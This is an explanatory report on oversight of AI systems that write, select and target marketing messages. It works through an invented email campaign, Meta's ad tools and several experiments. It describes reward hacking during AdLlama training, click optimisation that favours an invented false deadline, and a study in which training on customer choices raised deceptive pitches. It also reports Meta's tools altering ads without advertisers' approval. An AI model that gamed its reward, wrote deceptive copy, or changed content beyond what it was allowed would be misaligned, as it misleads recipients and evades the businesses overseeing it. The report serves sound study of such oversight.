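# Oversight of AI systems that influence people through marketing and advertising tools

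## AI systems that reach people without talking to them

Businesses use artificial intelligence to write, choose and target the messages they send to customers, such as marketing emails, phone notifications, and advertisements on search pages and social media. A marketing pipeline is the chain of software that does this work and delivers the messages. Overseeing one means finding out how it affects the people who receive its messages, and being able to correct it when it goes wrong. Regulators, researchers, advertisers and AI companies all have some part in this oversight. It is difficult because many AI rules and safety tests are designed around a person typing to a model, which the recipient of a marketing email doesn't do.

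This section covers AI systems whose output changes what a person sees or which offers reach them, when that person neither instructs the model nor converses with it. We call this person an exposed person. NIST, the US standards agency, already makes a similar distinction in *Appendix A*, its list of the roles people have around AI systems. The list has one entry for end users and another for affected individuals, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system or application". The second category is much wider than advertising and also includes, for example, a loan applicant whose bank scored them with a model.

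Chatbots fail the second condition because their users instruct them. Advertisements inside chatbots fail it too, though they are easy to confuse with the subject because they also combine AI and selling. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the documentation for the main assistants as of May 2026. ChatGPT could show some users labelled advertisements below its answers, Microsoft's Copilot placed them below the answer and used the whole conversation to trigger them, and Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of them. A more troubling form is what *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) calls "generated native advertising", where the model blends the product into the answer. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which 49% of users could not detect such advertisements, although those users had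 at least asked a question and could ask another.

A social media feed that only ranks existing posts changes what people see without conversing with them, so on a literal reading it meets both conditions. It is still out of scope because the subject is commercial messages that a model writes, selects or targets for a business, and an ordinary feed sorts what other users have posted. The boundary is less clear when a recipient replies to a marketing email and an AI sales agent answers. A conversation has then begun, and the rules for conversations fit better from that point on.

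### An invented campaign, in two versions

The following example and its figures are invented. A meal-kit company wants to win back 100,000 lapsed subscribers. An employee gives a language model the plain email the company used last time and asks for variants that will get more clicks. The model drafts 40. The company's email software then runs an adaptive test, which assigns more recipients to the better-performing variants as results come in.

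The winning variant says "your account closes tonight", which is false because the company has no plan to close anyone's account. This variant gets clicks from 3% of recipients, compared with 2% for the plain version, so sending it to the whole list would bring 3,000 clicks instead of 2,000. No employee asked for the false claim. The software's optimisation objective, the measured result it works to increase, was clicks.

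The set-up is close to real practice. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has deployed on its own platform for experiments. The main trial tested 10 human-written and 40 AI-refined versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients. The best AI-refined version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. The invented campaign has a 50% gain, in clicks rather than opens. The published prompts contain instructions to write text of about the same length that would "perform better" on the chosen engagement measure, but no instruction about accuracy.

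People at Meta reviewed the candidates before launch. The published results concern engagement, so they are not evidence that the winning emails misled anyone. A similar review might also have helped the meal-kit company, but only if the reviewer had read all 40 drafts and known that the accounts were staying open.

In the second version, the same company advertises on social media. It gives the platform a budget, its web address, some photographs and the goal of more clicks. The platform's tools produce the creatives, meaning the text and images of each advertisement. The platform also does the targeting through ad delivery, its automated choice of which eligible people see an advertisement. The line "Your account closes tonight" appears again, and the company's staff may not know it exists. This time, some of the people who see it have never had an account.

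In June 2026 Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite of advertising tools that requires advertisers to supply only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The bookseller Bookshop.org later discovered that Meta's software had added an illustration to one of its Meta advertisements without its staff's knowledge. A change to the account had switched on a generative feature, and the bookseller has since turned all such features off (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*).

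A discount, unlike an illustration, is a promise to the customer. In *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in November that Meta's tools had copied offers from a shop's website into its advertisements, although the shop had switched promotions off on the advertisement it was duplicating. Bram Van der Hallen, the marketing adviser who noticed this, traced it to another setting in the account. The discounts were genuine. The documented cases therefore include commercial offers and other content that no one at the business requested, but so far no invented deadline.

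### The parties and what each can see

Six parties can be involved in the campaign or affected by it. The table shows what each would normally see. Contracts and technical arrangements vary, and one company can hold several roles, as Meta does when it develops a model, builds the advertising tool and runs the platform.

| Party | Role in the meal-kit campaign | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
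|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Requests and outputs that pass through its own servers, within privacy limits | Who received which message, and what they did next |
| Tool vendor | Sells the email software built on the model | Prompts, variants and test results, often for many customers | Whether a claim about a customer's business is true |
| Business | Sets the goal and pays | Its own customer records; in the email version, all the variants and results | In the social media version, some of the finished creatives and who saw which |
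| Advertising agency | Runs the campaign for the business | Settings, budgets and summary results | Why the platform chose a given viewer; some changes after launch |
| Platform | Delivers the advertisements and may write them | Every creative, every viewer and every click | Whether the company is really closing accounts |
| Exposed person | Receives the message | One message | The other variants, the test, and the reason this one reached them |

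Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. When a vendor runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the developer receives none of the requests and so cannot see how the model is being used.

Whether anyone notices the false deadline depends mostly on who has which information. The business knows that the accounts are not closing. In the email version, it also has the 40 variants, so one careful employee could spot the false claim by comparing them with what the business knows. On social media, the platform has the creatives instead, so neither company has reason to notice a problem unless one shares its information with the other.

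Agencies are supposed to bridge that gap, but several complain that they cannot. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch described playing "Whac-A-Mole" to find features that Meta had switched on without telling its customers. Meta replied that since March 2026 it has saved advertisers' opt-outs and applied them to later campaigns. But in August an executive at another agency told Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, that AI changes could still appear on advertisements built before the feature existed. Agencies sell human control over campaigns, so they have an interest in complaining, but the Bookshop.org case fits their accounts.

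The business can also lose sight of its campaign when an intermediary buys the advertisements. In April 2026, Meta tightened its rules for companies that buy advertisements for others. Medina (2026) explains in *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* that these companies may not mix several clients in one advertising account unless they meet set conditions or Meta approves, and that a further transparency rule takes effect in February 2027.

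### Four things oversight needs

Oversight of any AI system that affects people requires notice to the person, records of what the system did, a way to test it, and someone answerable for the result. A conversation provides much of this by default. People who open a chatbot generally know they are using one, and the exchange leaves a transcript, usually on both sides. Anyone with an account can test the system by asking the same question twice or asking where a claim came from, and outside researchers and journalists regularly do this. Answerability is the least automatic of the four. Users can see the product's name, but who is liable for what the model writes is still an open legal question.

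Recipients of the meal-kit email know who sent it, but they do not know that a model wrote it or that the line about the account was chosen because it got the most clicks in a test. On social media, disclosure of AI use appears to be rare. *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12* (Rijo, 2026) reports a scan of 37,768 Meta advertising files that found 3,379 flagged as AI, of which only two disclosed it. Better labelling would be of limited help, because a recipient who read "made with AI" under the email would still believe that the account was closing. For this campaign, a useful notice would address the claim or the test, which an AI label does not cover.

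Records of what people were shown are scattered. An email stays in the recipient's inbox, but an advertisement on a phone is gone once the viewer scrolls past it. The losing variants survive only if the company or its vendor keeps them. Some systems hardly have a fixed advertisement to record. *Interactor* (2026) describes a search-advertising system that scores combinations of creative elements for each viewer and selects the highest-scoring one. For high-value traffic, it can also generate titles on the spot. Its builders tested it across more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million advertisement views, and it has served the platform's main traffic since late May 2026. Anyone checking what an advertiser showed the public on a given day would need a log of the combinations each viewer saw.

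Outside researchers have difficulty testing these systems because they can't enter prompts directly. A researcher could join the meal-kit company's mailing list, let a subscription lapse and wait, but would receive only one of the 40 variants. The people who run pipelines can test far more, but they choose what to measure. *Interactor* describes monitoring daily active users, searches per person and customers' lifetime value for signs of damage, all of which measure the platform's own health. It also describes having people assess a random sample of the creatives shown each month, which could catch a false deadline if the assessors had a way to check it.

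It is unclear who is responsible for the line of ad copy. The employee asked for copy that would get clicks, the vendor supplied a general tool, the developer never heard of the company, and the platform will cite its contract. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes an automated review process with some manual checks that "may not detect all policy violations", and advertisers are responsible for complying with the law and Meta's policies.

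In October 2026 Meta proposed to go further, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), which cited the trade magazine Adweek. The new terms would make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself switches on. Under the older wording that Adweek quoted, the advertiser's responsibility depended on choosing to use the tools. Meta paused the new terms in early November and kept the existing rules in place (The Express Tribune, *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place*, 2026; Southern, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, 2026). Both versions divide the risk between Meta and its advertisers without deciding what either owes to people who believe the advertisements.

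### Influence is not yet harm

Commercial persuasion is often lawful and useful, and is not in itself the problem. For example, a lapsed subscriber may be glad to hear that the price has dropped. Qiu and Mei worry about AI advertising, but they grant that people short of time and attention can benefit from systems that show them relevant products.

They also define commercial influence as a causal effect, the probability of an outcome with the intervention minus its probability without it. This definition shows why measuring influence cannot settle the matter. They have AI assistants in mind, but the same subtraction works for an email. With the plain version as the baseline, the false deadline has an effect of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, or one extra click for every hundred recipients.

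Suppose another of the 40 variants truthfully announces that the company has halved its delivery fee, and it also gets 3%. Its measured influence is the same, so the adaptive test treats the two variants the same. Somebody has to check both lines against what the company is doing to tell them apart.

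## How a marketing pipeline writes, selects and delivers a message

A marketing pipeline writes candidate messages, chooses between them and decides who receives each one. Much of the public detail about how this works comes from Meta, whose researchers and engineers have published accounts of several of its systems. The system that Lee and colleagues described in July 2026 is the closest to the email version of the meal-kit campaign, and it covers every step up to the choice of a winning text.

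### Writing and ranking the variants

The process starts with a text that a person wrote, such as a promotional email. The system prompts a language model for five alternatives that would do better on a chosen measure, such as the number of opens. A much smaller model, the ranker, scores and orders the five. The language model then receives the ranked list and writes a critique of which word choices, structures or angles "drive higher scores" and what to avoid. The system sends this critique back to the language model and requests five new versions that try to beat the current leader. The ranker then orders all ten. The system runs this procedure several times in parallel and sends the top text from each run to human reviewers before launch.

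This review is the only point where a person could catch a false claim before the message goes out. The paper gives no criteria for the review and does not report how many drafts reviewers rejected.

The language model stays unchanged. The system's information about what gets messages opened comes from the ranker, which Meta trained on earlier randomised tests from the same advertiser's account. In each test, random groups of people received different versions of one message. The ranker compares texts only within a single test, because audience and season also affect open rates and would distort comparisons between campaigns.

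It does so with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities of winning:

P(H ≻ L | M) = σ(s(H; M) − s(L; M))

H, M and L are three texts from the same past test, in descending order of engagement, and M serves as the reference. The symbol ≻ means "outperforms" and the vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that H does better than L as a replacement for M. On the right, s is the ranker's score for a proposed text given the reference text. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the ranker until it gives high probabilities to the results that occurred. In a new campaign, the human-written text is the reference, and the system sorts the variants by their scores.

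Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A lead of 0.3 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to σ(0.3), or about 57%. Lee and colleagues found roughly this lead when they compared texts that had been through one round of critique and rewriting with first drafts. They also scored the texts with a second ranker, trained on separate tests. On that ranker, the average gain was 0.36 after one round, but only 0.22 after two and 0.16 after three. The first ranker's scores hardly changed over the same rounds. The extra rewriting was fitting the text to peculiarities of the first ranker, so the deployed system stops after one round.

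### Testing on real recipients

The main experiment tested 10 human-written and 40 AI-refined emails, and the top six were all AI-refined. Part of the winner's 45.1% lead over the best human-written email may come from the number of attempts, since the best of 40 texts will tend to beat the best of 10 even when both groups are equally good on average. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human-written one, and it follows from the published rankings that at least half of the AI-refined emails did not.

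The ranker was also poor at picking the winner. The email it scored highest finished 43rd of 50, below the average human-written email, and it had ranked the eventual winner 19th. Six emails beat the best human-written one, and five of them were in the ranker's top thirty, but none were in its top ten. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model is useful for drawing up a long list but should not make the final choice.

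Two smaller experiments had similar results. In a push-notification campaign with 2.7 million recipients, the best of 10 AI-refined texts beat the best of 3 human-written ones by 46.7%. In a second email campaign with 2.1 million recipients, the best of 25 AI-refined texts beat the best of 7 human-written ones by 36.2%. All of these figures measure engagement, so they don't show whether the winning texts sold more.

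Because prediction is this unreliable, the pipeline depends on sending many variants to real people. The first batch of the main experiment divided recipients equally among the 50 emails. If the three batches were about the same size, each email went to about 34,000 of the 5.1 million recipients before any results came in. A misleading variant will therefore have reached many inboxes by the time it loses the test.

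After the first batch, the system uses Thompson sampling, which gives each variant a share of the next batch equal to the current probability that it is the best one. Suppose the meal-kit company sends two of its emails to 1,000 people each, and the plain version gets 20 clicks while the one with the false deadline gets 30. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After c clicks in n emails, the updated estimate of the click rate is the probability curve Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c).

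| | Plain version | "Your account closes tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 20 | 30 |
| Updated estimate of the click rate | Beta(21, 981) | Beta(31, 971) |
| Average of that estimate | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 percentage points | 0.55 percentage points |
| Share of the next batch | about 8% | about 92% |

The two averages differ by 1.0 percentage point, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.45² + 0.55²), or about 0.71 points. The difference is therefore 1.4 standard deviations above zero, which gives a probability of about 92% that the second email's true click rate is higher. If the next batch contains 10,000 emails, about 9,200 will carry the false deadline. If both click rates hold, the probability rises to about 99% after that batch.

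The calculation uses four numbers, two counts of emails and two counts of clicks. If the company actually closed the accounts that night, the sentence would become true and the 92% would stay the same. A false claim loses score for being false only if recipients recognise it as false and do not click. Complaints, refunds and cancelled subscriptions affect the score only if the company includes them in the optimisation objective. Experiments are needed to find out how often the most-clicked text is false.

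The adaptive rule also affects how many people see the leading variant before anyone has studied the results. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with 100,000 messages and compared Thompson sampling with an equal split. When the candidate list was long enough, both methods ended with an email that beat the best human-written one almost every time, but Thompson sampling lost fewer opens during the test. The equal split's open rate fell short of the best available email's by 0.442 times the open rate of the average human-written email, while Thompson sampling's fell short by 0.156 times. This benefits the business, but it also means that 92% of the second batch of meal-kit recipients get the false deadline, where an equal split would have sent it to half of them.

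### Training the writer on clicks

A company can also train the language model itself on advertising results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a tool that rewrites advertisers' text. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Meta derived the reward from clicks, whereas chatbot developers often derive it from people's comparisons of two answers.

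Facebook advertisers had been testing several human-written texts for the same advertisement for years. Meta used records of these tests to assemble about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, so the image, title and targeting could not explain a difference in clicks. It trained a reward model, again with the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). The model was right on about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

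The writer was a version of Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to imitate a set of selected advertisements. Further training adjusted it to maximise, on average:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the rewritten text and r is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the version before this training. The last term penalizes length, because the model otherwise tended to write too much. The weights β and α set the strength of these two penalties. No term measures accuracy, though the KL penalty probably gives it some indirect protection by keeping the model close to one that had learned to paraphrase existing advertisements.

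Even with these penalties, after a certain number of training steps the reward kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, a failure that machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. The team therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model. Raters can easily spot repetitive text, but they would have much more trouble judging whether a fluent sentence about an account closing was true unless they knew the advertiser's plans.

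Meta tested the new model, AdLlama, over ten weeks from February 2024 by randomly giving 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the older imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error reported by Jiang and colleagues implies a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The trial compared two AI models, so it doesn't show whether AI text beats human text.

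Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions better. Advertisers had to select each AI-written text before it could run, and they could edit it first. At the meal-kit company, someone who knows the business would therefore approve each text before the public sees it, which is a safeguard as long as that person reads the suggestions with some care.

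The two methods leave different evidence. In the email system, the prompts contain the instruction to maximise opens. With AdLlama, the advertiser only asks for variations of a text, and the preference for clicks is in the model's parameters, so a log of requests would look harmless. To find that preference, an investigator would have to know how Meta trained the model or compare its output with that of the older version.

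### Delivering a different advertisement to each person

The meal-kit company can email everyone on its list, but on a social media platform its advertisements compete with those of other businesses for a place on each person's screen. Meta's system has very little time to choose which advertisements to show, so it works in stages. According to Meta (2024), the first stage, retrieval, cuts tens of millions of candidate advertisements to a few thousand. Larger models then rank these by their predicted value to the viewer and to the advertiser to determine what the person sees.

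Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, arranges advertisements in a hierarchy and searches only the more promising branches. Earlier versions relied on many hand-written rules and offered limited personalisation. The trade news site PPC Land reported that by the third quarter of 2025 Andromeda was also doing the early part of the ranking. Meta says it redesigned the system partly because the supply of AI-made advertisements was growing. More than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million advertisements in one month.

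The email system uses Thompson sampling to estimate one click rate for each variant across all recipients. A delivery system instead makes a separate prediction for each pairing of a person and an advertisement, so there may be no overall winner. It could show "Your account closes tonight" mainly to people whose past behaviour suggests that they respond to deadlines, while most other users never see it. These predictions can also skew delivery between groups of people without any request from the advertiser.

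One of the models behind these predictions is Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta's engineers explained in November 2025 that GEM is a recommendation model whose design borrows from large language models and whose training is on a similar scale. Despite the word "generative" in its name, it does not write advertisements. It learns from the content of advertisements and from how people interact with both advertisements and ordinary posts. Its inputs include a person's age, location and a history of up to thousands of clicks, views and other actions.

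GEM affects what people see mostly by improving the hundreds of smaller models that Meta runs to make predictions for particular products and purposes. One technique is knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model trains on GEM's predictions. These predictions can be out of date by the time the smaller model uses them, so an extra component corrects them with recent results. The smaller models can also reuse GEM's internal representations or some of its parameters. Meta credits GEM with 5% more conversions, such as purchases, from advertisements on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025.

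GEM produces no advertising text, so asking it to write a deceptive advertisement would be pointless. But it can still help one spread if the smaller models learn from it that certain people are likely to click. Someone investigating the false deadline would need one set of records to find out which tool wrote the line, and another to find out why the advertisement reached the people it did.

Advertisers use most of this system through Advantage+, Meta's name for its automated settings and campaign types. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and materials such as images and text, and the system decides who sees which version, where it appears and at what price.

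### What is automated now, and what companies have announced

Meta's Advantage+ already automates decisions about audience, placement, budget and price. Meta also released the first version of its AI tool for drafting text in November 2023, and by June 2026 more than 8 million advertisers were using its generative tools, according to figures from the company's marketing chief that PPC Land (2026) reported.

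Not all AI advertising tools require human approval. The Meta text tool that Jiang and colleagues studied required the advertiser to select every variation, but some of Meta's other features have changed advertisements by default. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had enrolled it in an AI image tool without its consent. By then a distorted picture of a bicycle had run on Instagram for about a week, according to PPC Land. To stop the picture, someone at REI would first have had to discover that the feature was on.

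Other steps were in limited testing in 2026. In June, Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite whose creative part shows advertisers which of their advertisements perform well, helps them generate new ones on that basis and tests the results. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Only selected advertisers had access at that point. Meta was also testing a way for an advertiser's team to approve AI changes inside the tool, which would help with cases like REI's if companies use it.

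The loop is a significant change from AdLlama, which learned once from a fixed set of human-written advertisements. Jiang and colleagues had suggested that later versions could learn repeatedly from the results of AI-written text and discover formats that no advertiser had tried. The June tool brings results back to the advertiser and into the next round of drafts. Meta did not imply in its announcement that it retrains the underlying model each time. Even without retraining, a misleading line that got many clicks in one round could become the starting point for the next.

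Meta has also announced tools that would take over more of the employee's work. In October 2026 it said that its business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers, would be able to generate ad content, update targeting and change budgets (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). The employee would then be talking to an AI system, although the people who receive the advertisements still would not.

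Meta also announced a change to the advertisement itself for summer 2026. PPC Land reports that for sales campaigns the system would use product data, such as title, price, availability and description, to assemble the best-performing advertisement for each viewer in real time. These advertisements are easier to check than freely written ones because a reviewer can compare each element with the advertiser's catalogue, but there is still no single finished advertisement to approve in advance.

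In 2025 Campaign Asia reported that Meta aimed to let brands fully create and target advertisements with AI by the end of 2026. Rijo reported that, as of September 2026, advertisers were still providing the materials as well as the objective and budget. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said it was working to combine the AI systems behind Facebook, Instagram and advertising recommendations into one. If that happens, outsiders may find it harder to separate the effect of ad delivery from that of the ordinary feed.

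Some researchers want to generate a new advertisement at serving time, when a person is about to see it, rather than choose or assemble one. This already happens with short text, such as the titles that *Interactor* generates for search advertisements, but for video it is still a proposal. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) outlines a system in which one AI agent plans an advertisement for a particular viewer, a second produces it, a third checks it and a fourth revises the approach after seeing how the viewer reacts. The system could also plan a sequence of advertisements. In the paper's example, a person first sees a story about rushing out on a weekday and waiting for coffee, then one about a relaxed coffee routine at home, and only later a direct pitch for an espresso machine. Someone who examined only the first advertisement would miss most of the persuasion.

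Cost and delay are the main practical obstacles. Xu and colleagues suggest making likely videos ahead of time, or showing a prepared opening while the system generates the rest. Their experiments were small and involved no live campaign. For each of two tasks, they took 50 users from existing datasets, paired each user with five products, and had an AI model score the videos from 0 to 10. For advertisements inserted into another video, personalising the content raised the score for matching the viewer's interests from 2.24 to 8.32. The score for faithfulness to the product, which includes factual consistency, fell from 9.58 to 7.89. The checking agent is supposed to catch deceptive content before a video goes out, and in individual demonstrations it rejected a competitor's product and an unauthorised celebrity portrait. The scored experiments ran only the planning and production agents, so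 they don't measure how many false claims the checker would catch.

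## What experiments show about influence and deception

The email experiment that Lee and colleagues described measured opens, a form of engagement. Opens do not show whether a message changes what people believe or buy, or whether it leaves them worse off. Most experiments on AI advertising measure only one of these three outcomes.

### Clicks, purchases and harm

Qiu and Mei write their causal definition of commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

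influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

In this formula, x is the outcome (such as someone choosing a product), u is the person's preferences, c is the situation, π is the commercial intervention, and ∅ is no intervention. "Do" means that someone imposes the intervention, as an experimenter does when assigning messages at random. A company that instead emailed only its keenest customers would see many purchases even if the email had no effect.

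Applying the formula to the meal-kit campaign requires choosing an outcome and a baseline. The table extends the invented example. Each column shows what would happen over a month if the company treated the same 100,000 people in the way the column describes.

| Outcome | No email | Plain email | "Your account closes tonight" | Effect of the false version compared with the plain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
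| Clicks | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | +1,000 (0.01 per person) |
| New subscriptions | 300 | 500 | 560 | +60 (0.0006 per person) |
| Refund requests | 15 | 25 | 60 | +35 (0.00035 per person) |

The email with the false deadline brings in 260 more subscriptions than sending nothing and 60 more than the plain email. The 60 is the better measure of what the false claim added. Compared with the plain email, subscriptions rise by 12% and refund requests more than double, but a company that tracks only clicks would consider the false deadline a success because clicks rise by half.

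Refund requests probably undercount the harm. Some people will subscribe because of the deadline and never ask for their money back, and others will spend time trying to save an account that was never at risk. To measure the harm properly, the company would have to find out how many people would have acted differently if they had known the truth. Its adaptive test records only clicks, and only for people who got one of the emails, so it provides just two of the nine counts in the table, the clicks for the plain email and for the false deadline.

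### Field experiments on messages people can't answer

Companies often optimise for clicks because purchases are rare. Jiang and colleagues found the purchase rate too noisy to work with, and call the click-through rate a proxy for it. An 11-month randomised trial by Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), reported in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, suggests that the proxy can be a poor one. All three work for Aampe, which sells the kind of software tested. The trial covered 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app, much like the meal-kit company's lapsed subscribers. AI agents assembled a notification for each person from parts that marketers had written, and chose when and how to send it. A tenth of the audience kept receiving the app's usual messages.

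During the first four months, while marketers kept updating the parts, the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%. Days with any positive activity in the app rose by 2.8%, and days with a conversion, such as a purchase, rose by 0.3% (±0.24 points). The agents then ran for seven months without the marketers. The gain in notification opens was still 57%, but the gain in conversions was 0.2% (±0.27 points), which is too small to distinguish from zero.

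These percentages have different bases, since many purchases never involve a notification. Some of the extra opens probably replaced visits that people would have made anyway. Even so, judging the messages by the 65% figure would greatly overestimate their effect on sales. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou had a similar result with notifications that a language model wrote and a second model ranked by predicted clicks. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 14.08% more clicks on the messages the system replaced, but only 0.067% more daily users.

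Neither trial measured regret. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on that. It analyses seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer, one of which covered 13.7 million people who received marketing notifications on a single day in December 2023. The control group got messages from a pool of about 2,000 written by staff. In the treatment group, about 40% of people got AI-written messages instead, in nearly 2.7 million versions.

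The share of people who bought something was 3.0% higher in the treatment group. Because only about 0.16% of people bought anything, this comes to 48 extra buyers per million. Total sales were 1.6% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fang and colleagues then followed the purchases for a year to see whether persuasive or invented text had led people into bad decisions. The share of orders that buyers returned was 11.4% lower in the treatment group.

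The fall in the return rate counts against the idea that AI-written marketing generally tricks people into buying. The 3% of extra buyers cannot explain the fall by themselves, since the rate would have dropped by only about 3% even if none of them had returned anything. But the fall is surprisingly large for a line of text on a phone. Only 40% of the group got AI messages, so if the messages caused all of it, returns among those people must have dropped by more than a quarter. It would be good to see another retailer repeat the test.

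Fang and colleagues point out that returns also miss some dissatisfaction, because sending a product back takes effort. One member of the team worked for the retailer and two were consultants to it. The more important limitation for the meal-kit case is that the experiment compared AI writing with human writing, rather than a model before and after someone optimised it for clicks, so it can't show what the optimisation does.

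### Asking people which advertisement they prefer

Surveys are cheaper than field trials and allow closer control over what people see. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys about a fictitious phone, the Xphone.

The first experiment tested whether a model could tailor advertisements to personality, using 400 US participants. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, wrote one-line advertisements for people high in openness (roughly, an appetite for new ideas) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The human-written versions came from earlier research. Each participant rated one advertisement, picked a favourite from all four, then took a personality test. The AI and human versions effectively tied, with 51.1% and 48.9% of the choices.

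Participants high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after reading the AI's advertisement tailored to that trait, compared with 3.69 for other participants. For neuroticism, the difference went the other way and was not significant. Tailoring seemed to work for openness, but both comparisons are between different people reading the same text, so they don't isolate the effect of tailoring. People high in openness may be more interested in a new phone whatever the advertisement says.

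The second survey had 800 US participants and used complete advertisements with images. Each participant chose between an AI-made and a human-made advertisement built on the same persuasion technique, without knowing which was which. Overall, 59.1% chose the AI version.

| Technique | Chose the AI advertisement | Correctly guessed which one was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% | 62.5% |
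| Consensus (popularity) | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Cognition (product features) | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Scarcity (limited time or supply) | 51.5% | 31.0% |

Meguellati and colleagues describe the overall effect as medium, with a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.37. They calculated it by comparing 59.1% with 40.9%, but these are the two shares of the same set of choices. Measured against an even split, h is 0.18, which is small by the usual convention. The survey also used only one pair of advertisements for each technique, so it provides good evidence of how Americans react to those four pairs but much weaker evidence about AI advertising in general.

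The scarcity result is the most relevant to "Your account closes tonight". The AI and human versions did equally well, and Meguellati and colleagues suggest that people distrust urgency whoever writes it. However, both advertisements used urgency, so testing whether it works would require a comparison with an advertisement that had no deadline.

After choosing an advertisement, participants guessed which one AI had made, and 58.4% were right. Of those who guessed correctly, 50.3% had chosen the AI version, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong. Meguellati and colleagues call this 21.2-point gap a "detection penalty" and argue that AI advertisements still do better despite it, because 50.3% is more than the 40.9% that human advertisements received overall. The fairer comparison is within the group that guessed correctly, where 235 people chose the AI version and 232 chose the human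 one.

Detection may not have caused the gap. The question about AI came after the choice, so some participants may have assumed that the advertisement they liked was the human one. Participants also didn't know which advertisement was AI-written when they chose, so the results can't be used to predict how an AI label would affect choices. They suggest that people can't reliably protect themselves by spotting AI text, especially in the scarcity pair, where more than two-thirds of participants misidentified it.

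People spend no money when they choose a picture of an imaginary phone. These preferences are useful for deciding which advertisements deserve a field test, but they are weak evidence about purchases and no evidence about regret.

### Training a model to win simulated customers

None of these studies tested whether optimisation makes the text less truthful. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did, and it is the best-known evidence that optimisation has this effect.

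El and Zou used two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions. The prompt asked for text that encouraged people to buy "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, compared two pitches for the same product and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before each pitch. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

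The experiment compared the trained models with their untrained versions on 1,024 new products. A score of zero means each side won half of the customers' choices. GPT-4o flagged pitches that might amount to unfair or deceptive practices.

| Model and training | Gain in share of choices | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | +6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
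| Llama, with text feedback | +5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | +0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | +0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama was trained only on winning pitches, sales rose by 6.3% and pitches flagged as deceptive rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training Llama with text feedback, and it is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. The term "sales" also overstates what was measured, because every simulated customer had to pick one of two pitches and could not decide to buy nothing.

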